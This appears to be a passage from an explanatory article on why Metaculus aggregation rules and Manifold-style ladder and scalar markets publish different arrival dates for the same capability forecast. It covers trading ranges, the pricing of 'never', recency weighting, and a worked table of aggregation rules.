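For 2040, the trader would pay at most 47 cents for a 60% chance of a dollar. At any price between 47 and 77 cents, they would keep their money elsewhere, so the price could stay in that range uncorrected. The range extends further above the trader's probability than below it, most noticeably for 2030. Early deadlines can therefore remain overpriced, which makes the implied dates too early. An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money traders have tied up.

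No contract's price isolates the probability of "never". A ladder can't distinguish arrival after its last deadline from no arrival at all. A contract on whether the capability will ever arrive could never pay the people who bet against it. A scalar contract has to specify a payment for "never". If it counts "never" as 2100, moving one percentage point of probability from 2035 to "never" makes the expected date about eight months later.

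### The same people, different years

Two platforms can therefore publish quite different years for the same question even if their users hold identical views. The table below again uses three forecasters like A and two like B. The first column of dates weights everyone equally. The second uses Metaculus's recency weights and assumes that the two forecasters like B updated last, which gives them 57% of the weight.

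| Published figure | Equal weights | Late forecasters updated last |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the CDFs at each date | 2032.0 | 2045.0 |
| Median of the linear pool | 2034.7 | 2039.4 |
| Scalar price, equal money | 2037.2 | 2037.2 |

With equal weights, the choice of figure alone moves the date by more than five years. Recency weighting can move it even more, although on a question with thousands of forecasters, a few dozen people would need to update in the same direction to cause a change this large.

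To measure how much of a real gap comes from the rule, an analyst would start with the individual forecasts. The Metaculus data download includes both individual and combined forecasts, according to the interface guide. The analyst could apply each rule to the 201-point CDFs, see which one reproduces the published curve, and repeat the calculation without recency weights. The mean of that curve, calculated with the market's cutoff and treatment of "never", would give a date comparable with Manifold's.

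The reverse conversion is impossible because a scalar market records trades and prices, but not what each trader believes about every date. Any remaining gap could come from different people, different incentives or thin trading. To separate these causes, an organizer could ask one group to forecast on Metaculus and trade on Manifold in the same week.
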